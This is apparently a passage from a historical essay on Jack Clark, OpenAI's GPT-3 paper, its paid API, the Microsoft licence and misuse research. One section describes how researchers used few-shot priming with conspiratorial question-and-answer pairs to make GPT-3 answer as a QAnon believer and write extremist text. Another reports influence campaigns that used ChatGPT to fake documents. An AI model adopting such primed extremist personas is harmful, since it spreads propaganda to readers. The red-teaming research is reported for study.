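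Some readers doubted early on that OpenAI's trend could last. According to *On AI and Compute*, Ryan Carey pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest projects. Companies were making up the difference by spending more, and they could not keep increasing their spending at that rate for long. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Clark had also been a fellow, projected the 3.4-month doubling into the future. According to Sevilla and colleagues, they concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made it unsustainable, and that a slowdown might have begun. Amodei and Hernandez had themselves written that cost would eventually limit the trend, but they expected it could continue for several more years.

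Ben Garfinkel raised a deeper objection in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, which he revised in February 2019, four months before Clark's testimony. He accepted the figures and argued that they could be bad news for AI progress. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken far more compute than they thought, then compute was less productive than they thought. Under Clark's version of Moore's law, compute would have doubled between three and four times in those years, but OpenAI counted 18 doublings. If the same progress took 18 doublings, each one produced about a fifth as much. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually take rapidly rising costs as a reason for pessimism, and Garfinkel asked why AI should be different.

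This undercuts Clark's first conclusion, that the 300,000-fold increase meant AI might progress faster than people expected. Garfinkel was also right that such growth could not last. But he expected progress to slow soon, and then disappoint, unless something major changed, which fits the following years less well. Growth in the largest models slowed after about 2018, yet language models improved greatly, and Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of their gains over a decade to scale.

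Measures of compute also leave out improvements in algorithms. Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. They warned that they had few data points, from a handful of tasks. But if the compute needed for other abilities falls in a similar way, an agency that watched only the largest training runs would miss how quickly old abilities come within reach of people with little money. Clark later saw this as the main lesson of GPT-2.

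The failed forecast does little to weaken Clark's policy proposals. University budgets could not keep up with compute that doubled every six months either. OpenAI's mistake also supports the case for a permanent measuring service, because a company's blog post became a standard reference for policymakers, and outside researchers did not start correcting it in print until 2021.

### The OECD expert groups

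Clark also worked on measurement through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compiles statistics and agrees on policy standards. He was an invited expert in AIGO, the OECD's first expert group on AI, which met between September 2018 and February 2019 to help prepare principles for AI. Governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. A month later Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the House Science Committee, opened the hearing at which Clark testified. She mentioned that the United States had endorsed the principles and said the hard part would be turning them into action.

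One recommendation adopted with the Principles is that governments encourage internationally comparable metrics for AI research, development and deployment. Clark had been asking Congress for something similar. But AIGO had more than 50 members, and governments negotiated the final text, so his membership is not evidence that he was responsible for the recommendation.

In 2020 the OECD replaced AIGO with a larger network of experts, ONE AI, and Clark became a co-chair of its working group on classifying AI systems. The group started work that year, his last at OpenAI. The OECD published the group's framework in February 2022, when he was at Anthropic.

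The framework sorts AI systems along five dimensions: the people and environment they affect, the economic setting, the data and other input, the type of model, and the task and output. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, affects people who may not know it exists and cannot easily refuse it. The setting is recruitment, the data may be records of past hiring, the model has learned its own rules from those records, and the output is a ranking that a manager may or may not follow. A program that uses the same kind of model to sort fruit would differ on almost everything else, and few people would want to regulate it the same way.

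The classification scheme was meant to let officials specify which systems a rule covers and let countries compare their counts of systems and records of accidents. It works best for a program with one use. A model such as GPT-3 can both rank applicants and write advertisements, so officials have to classify each use separately, and the model itself has no obvious category.

The OECD also set up a task force on compute, on which Clark served after he left OpenAI. The concept note for the task force dates from October 2020. In "AI and Compute", Amodei and Hernandez had set aside the capacity of data centres because they wanted to know how powerful a single model could be. The task force wanted to know how much computing capacity each country had for AI, and whether it was enough. Its report, *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that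 many governments had written national AI strategies without fully checking whether they had the computing power to carry them out.

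## GPT-3, the paid API and Clark's departure

OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in a paper in May 2020. In June it began offering access through an API, which let customers send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Clark left in December and cofounded Anthropic, which launched publicly in 2021.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. It was unusually good at few-shot prompting, in which a user types some examples of a task and then a new case. For instance, a user could type several English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, and GPT-3 would translate it. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. It therefore doesn't require the technical skill or large dataset that fine-tuning does, which made GPT-3 more useful but also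 easier to misuse.

The paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 31 authors and lists what each did. Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts, which covered bias, human assessments of the model and its wider effects on society. He advised the five colleagues who worked on these subjects and was one of the ten authors who wrote the text. Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell ran the experiments with human readers, Ariel Herbert-Voss analysed malicious use, and Sandhini Agarwal tested for bias.

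### What the GPT-3 paper tested

Sastry and Askell tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They took 25 articles from the website Newser and gave the headlines and subheadings to GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it, which wrote articles of about 200 words. Each model made five attempts at each article, and the researchers automatically used the one closest in length to the original. Unlike the Cornell researchers who had worked with GPT-2, they did not pick out the most convincing text.

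"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, reports a test of whether people could tell generated news articles from real ones. About 80 Americans took part for each model, and half the articles each person read were real. Readers judged correctly 86 percent of the time when the fakes came from a deliberately bad model, but only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, when they came from GPT-3. A smaller test with articles of about 500 words, based on Reuters stories, also gave 52 percent.

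The experiment measured whether people recognised generated text, not whether the text would change their minds. Readers were also told not to look anything up, although factual errors can give a generated article away. The results for the smaller models may matter more for policy. Readers were right only 55 percent of the time about articles from a version with 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. A competitor could therefore produce short news articles that most people could not identify as fake without matching GPT-3.

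Herbert-Voss's threat analysis was more reassuring. OpenAI was still watching the kinds of forums it had monitored after releasing GPT-2, where talk of misuse had risen and fallen with press coverage. It still found no successful misuse. Professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of well-funded groups, such as those working for governments. The analysts thought language models might not be worth a large investment yet, because nobody had shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and their output was hard to control.

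The paper also argues that a disinformation bot whose posts made sense 99 percent of the time would still need a person to catch the incoherent ones, which would limit how many posts it could make. That limit is a real problem for a government agency trying to stay hidden, but a spammer can ignore it.

Agarwal found that GPT-3 reproduced stereotypes from its training data. For 83 percent of 388 occupations, it was more likely to follow an opening such as "The detective was a" with a male word than a female one. This bias was stronger when the person was described as competent. GPT-3 also described women by their looks more often than it did men, and it used words such as "terrorism" more often with Islam than with other religions.

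In five of the seven models she tested for racial bias, the words associated with Black people had the lowest sentiment scores. The gap between races was slightly smaller in the larger models. Because the method scores single words, a passage about slavery can lower the score of the people it discusses, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Still, OpenAI was about to launch a paid API, and ordinary customers would encounter these problems without any malicious intent.

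### Selling access

OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020. It was the company's first commercial product, as Vanian (2020) noted in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. It started as a free two-month trial for selected users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, but not Clark, signed the launch post, *OpenAI API* (2020).

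The signatories gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. Revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used downloaded copies, whereas an API would also serve small ones. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, whereas it could not recall a published model.

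| | GPT-2, after staged release | GPT-3, through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | People and companies OpenAI approves |
| What OpenAI can do about misuse | Delay larger versions, but not recall published ones | End a user's access |
| What OpenAI can monitor | Public forums, partners' findings | Use of its own service |
| What outsiders can study | The model itself | Mainly the text it returns |
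| Who earns money | Anyone who builds on it | OpenAI and its customers |

The ability to cut off users is the best of the three arguments, and it addresses the main weakness of staged release. But the point about cost partly undercuts it. If only large companies could run GPT-3, publishing it would not have let small-time spammers use it directly. The danger would have come from a company that ran the model for others without checking how they used it.

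OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live, asking who would use it and how open-ended it was. A program that wrote unlimited text on any subject was riskier than one in which a person approved every output. The company promised to end API access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

The API also fit with Clark's comment about GPT-2 in February 2019 that if developers can't anticipate all of a model's abilities, "you have to prod it to see what it can do" (reprinted in Hern, 2020, *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*). He added that many people outside OpenAI were better at thinking up malicious uses. An API lets such people experiment while the company keeps control of the model.

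That control made it harder for outside researchers to study OpenAI's models. In 2019 they had complained that they could not check OpenAI's results, but they could at least download each version of GPT-2 as it came out. With GPT-3 they needed permission from the company whose product they were studying. By September 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants but was admitting very few researchers, with priority for work on fairness and representation. It also constantly upgraded the service, so a researcher who repeated an experiment later might not be testing the same system.

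### Critics and the Microsoft licence

Some people asked why OpenAI seemed less worried about GPT-3 than about the much weaker GPT-2. VentureBeat's *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* noted that the timing of the releases fitted OpenAI's business plan. The company had set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

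Others thought OpenAI was moving too fast. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, said GPT-3 could easily produce toxic language, Axios reported in *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he shared the concern. He said OpenAI had begun with a closed trial partly to do safety reviews, and had added a toxicity filter, on by default. Anima Anandkumar, who had criticised the decision to withhold GPT-2, now complained that GPT-2 produced racist and sexist paragraphs without cherry-picking. Clark discussed this with her on Twitter, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

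These two groups of critics wanted different things. More openness would have helped researchers find GPT-3's biases, but it would also have let developers use the model without the filter. OpenAI's approach was a compromise that also earned it money.

On 22 September Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3" and said this would help democratise AI. OpenAI did not use the word "exclusive" in its announcement, *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (2020), and stressed that API customers would keep their access. Bernard (2023) explained in *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk* that Microsoft could work with the underlying code and adapt it, while everyone else could only use the service.

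The subheading of MIT Technology Review's article *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) contrasted the lab's mission to benefit humanity with a deal "benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". Elon Musk, a cofounder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, called the licence "the opposite of open".

OpenAI's safety argument does not rebut this criticism, because fear of misuse is a reason to keep GPT-3 from the public, and perhaps to share it with a few careful partners, but it does not explain why there should be only one. The obvious explanation is money. OpenAI had at least been candid about that, listing revenue first among its reasons for choosing an API.

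In a footnote to his June 2019 testimony, Clark had given a reason for being "so blunt" with Congress. That reason also no longer applied once OpenAI had the API. By his own reasoning, officials now had more cause to ask what OpenAI's policy staff might be leaving out.

### Extremist text and the risk of copies

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism was one of the first outside teams to test GPT-3. In 2019 its researchers had to fine-tune GPT-2 for 10 to 12 hours to produce convincing manifestos, and the resulting model could write little else. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that with GPT-3 they needed only a short prompt.

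McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory built on anonymous posts by someone who claimed to have secret government information. When they asked whether this person was really a military intelligence official, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence for it. They then put three conspiratorial questions and answers at the start of the prompt and asked again. This time GPT-3 answered yes, and it kept answering as a QAnon believer would for most of the questions that followed. It could also imitate discussions on a neo-Nazi forum and write antisemitic text in Russian from an English prompt. To avoid choosing only the best results, they took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

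Their work shows clearly that few-shot prompting had made propaganda easier to produce. It is weaker evidence about radicalisation, because the two researchers judged the text themselves and did not test its effect on readers. They called OpenAI's safeguards "strong" and worried more about copies of GPT-3 without them. OpenAI had given them access, but their warning reflected poorly on its strategy, since the API's safeguards cover only OpenAI's own model.

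On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Clark was the third of four authors of the report on the meeting, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage et al., 2021). The participants discussed who should have access to such models and what norms should govern their release. Some thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results, and should use that time to set an example. The meeting's rules did not allow the report to name speakers, so it does not show which of these opinions Clark held.

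The staged release of GPT-2 had lasted about as long as this estimated lead of six to nine months. Keeping GPT-3 behind an API could prevent misuse of that model for years, but on this estimate it would delay misuse of similar models only briefly. An agreement among developers was therefore more important, but they had not reached one in 2020.

Clark later described how little developers know about a model when they release it. In a March 2023 comment, reproduced on Willison's page of items tagged "jackclark", he wrote that GPT-4, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang", meaning that it could do more than OpenAI or its partners had discovered. He concluded that nobody knew all the ways it could be misused either. That uncertainty is a good reason for a developer to keep the power to change or withdraw access. But in another comment on the same page, Clark complained that the future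 was "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups of people experimented with it and were afraid to use their power.

### How people misused GPT-3

OpenAI gave its first detailed account of actual misuse in March 2022, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. OpenAI said it had caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Its defences had focused on political disinformation, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies. Clark, by then at Anthropic, commented on a draft of the account.

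The GPT-3 paper's forecasts of misuse were partly right. The paper listed spam as a likely misuse, but OpenAI had expected disinformation to be more prominent. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. When OpenAI relaxed the limit for some customers, they broke the rules about as often as before. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material could be more dangerous than long articles.

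OpenAI also admitted that it had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have. This suggests some of the biases Agarwal measured were avoidable.

The 2022 account is the best evidence in favour of the API. OpenAI could not have stopped these users, or learned much about them, if they had been running their own copies. But the company published no statistics on the incidents and could count only those it detected. Skilled propagandists are the most likely to escape detection, so the small amount of disinformation in its records does not prove there was little of it.

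Organised propagandists eventually used OpenAI's models. In October 2026 the company said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Officials had to deny some of the claims. The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

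The analysts OpenAI consulted in 2020 doubted that cheap text alone would be much use to a government, and the contrast between the Iranian articles and the comments fits that view. Controlling access also did not prevent either campaign, since the operators used OpenAI's own service until the company caught them.

### Clark leaves for Anthropic

Clark was still an OpenAI employee at the October 2020 workshop. He had left by the time the workshop report appeared in February 2021, and the report listed his affiliation as the AI Index. Dario Amodei, who had designed and led the research on GPT-3, also left and cofounded Anthropic with him. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, it said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products.

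In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or because he objected to selling AI. He said he had wanted to pursue his own vision with people he trusted. The departures had looked like a protest against OpenAI's commercial turn because they came three months after the Microsoft licence. Amodei was speaking four years later as the head of a competitor, and Clark may have had other reasons. Amodei's account does fit Anthropic's later business, since the company sells access to its models much as OpenAI does.

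Clark therefore never returned to the position he had described in his 2019 footnote. When he appeared before a House committee on competition with China in June 2025, he was Anthropic's cofounder and head of policy, and he had a direct financial interest in what Congress did about AI competition and safety. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless developers also got safety right.

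In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with GPT-3. It explained in 2022 that it had started with approved users and ended the API's waitlist only after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.
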